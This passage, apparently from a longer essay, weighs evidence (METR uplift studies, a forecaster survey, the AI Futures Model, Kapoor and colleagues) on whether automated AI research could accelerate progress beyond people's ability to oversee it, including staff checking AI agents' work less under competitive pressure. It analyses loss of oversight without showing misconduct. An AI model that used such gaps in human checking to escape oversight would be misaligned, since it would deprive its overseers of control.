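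Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding how the whole project fits together. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task. On that guess, an AI would need a horizon of about 330 hours to take on a 1,000-hour project. If horizons double every 131 days, AIs would reach 330 hours about seven months before they reached 1,000.

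The argument works better for software than for research. Programmers can agree in advance how an online shop's checkout page and stock records will fit together, but researchers often cannot plan the next experiment until they have the results of the last one. Cotra's own example of a task that might truly take a year is a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture. Many copies of an AI could still test rival explanations or work on separate projects at the same time, if the company had enough computing power.

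### Speed-ups before the threshold

AI can speed up research long before it can complete a project alone. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

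That figure compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI may be larger. However, running time is easy to measure, and a better model might help less with a project whose success is harder to judge.

METR (2026) used a game with three players to explore what much longer horizons might do. The results suggested that models with 17 times the time horizon of those available in February 2026 might make people about three times as productive as they were with the February models. If the speed-up is a power of the time horizon h, this gives:

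speed-up ∝ h^0.39

Each doubling of the horizon then makes the work about 31% faster. Extending the horizon from a work-week to 500 hours makes it about 2.7 times as fast, with no sudden jump at 500. The exponent comes from one small game, so the real relationship could be quite different, but a gradual speedup makes more sense than an abrupt one at a particular horizon.

The best evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone sped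 up progress by at least 50%.

METR warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, AI was already having a large effect when the best models had a horizon of about a work-week and could not answer an open research question well enough to publish. A forecaster who waits for AI to complete typical projects alone would miss that effect.

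### How much faster progress might become

The fourth premise requires a larger acceleration, one that people cannot keep up with. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on how likely that was. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events in general, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. Tripling meant that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

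The forecasters then revised their estimates on the assumption that AI had reached various levels of ability:

| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

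METR points out that assuming AI could complete month-long projects removed most of the disagreement between the groups. Almost all of this came from the superforecasters changing their minds, and both groups still thought that progress would probably not triple. The experts' forecasts changed more when they assumed that AI could replace researchers. They evidently did not think that completing month-long projects would be enough for that, which is the doubt about the third premise.

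The deadline may also have kept the estimates low. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by about the beginning of 2027. An AI that reached the required ability late in 2027 would have to speed up progress much more than threefold to make up for the slower months earlier in the period.

The survey supports using long projects as a warning sign, but not necessarily because of their length. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long problems, partly because many already expected this to happen by 2027. The hypothetical month-long projects were open-ended as well as longer, and one participant noted that RE-Bench left out novelty and open-ended planning. The forecasters may have cared more about those features than about the extra weeks. The medians are also rough because the survey had only 18 participants.

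The AI Futures Model shows why even full automation might not lead to runaway progress. As AI's research taste improves, it gets more out of each experiment, but as it uses up the easier ideas, each further gain takes more research. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even without more computing power. Otherwise, the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

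In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work) within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's assessment found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further. This makes a quick end to the acceleration less likely, but people were still doing much of the choosing and judging, so the assessment could not show how research would go without them.

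### Whether people could keep up

The METR survey also asked about extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use in a single year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but their estimates remained far apart. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

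None of these events is the same as losing oversight. People could keep control of AI while it transformed the energy supply, or lose track of what a company's AI was doing without any immediate disaster. So although the survey shows how much forecasters disagree about the effects of fast progress, it leaves the fourth premise largely untested.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that AI's effects on society will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them.

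Kapoor and colleagues also object to the evidence behind many forecasts of self-improving AI. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. Their main evidence about research is the study in which experts rejected two AI-written papers. That study shows a gap in mid-2026, but showing that the gap is growing would require repeated tests of the same kind, which they plan to run.

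If they are right about the pace of change in society, that answers only part of the fourth premise. Slow regulation in hospitals does not slow an AI company's work on its own models. The company could develop several new generations of models before most organisations had adapted to the first, and its staff could lose the ability to check those models in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues do not rely on slow adoption for safety. They want a range of defences in addition to making AI systems behave as intended, and consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected.

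Staff attention may limit oversight inside a company. In METR's game, agents could build a first version of an idea within hours, so players no longer spent days thinking it over first. Players spent all their time trying to understand the results when a task was well within the agents' abilities, and all of it checking the agents' work when the task was near the edge of those abilities.

A company in that position can wait for its staff to catch up and lose some of the speed, or it can let them check less. The fourth premise becomes more plausible if competition discourages waiting. This could happen before AI can do a whole research project, since the players were already short of time while still choosing the ideas themselves.
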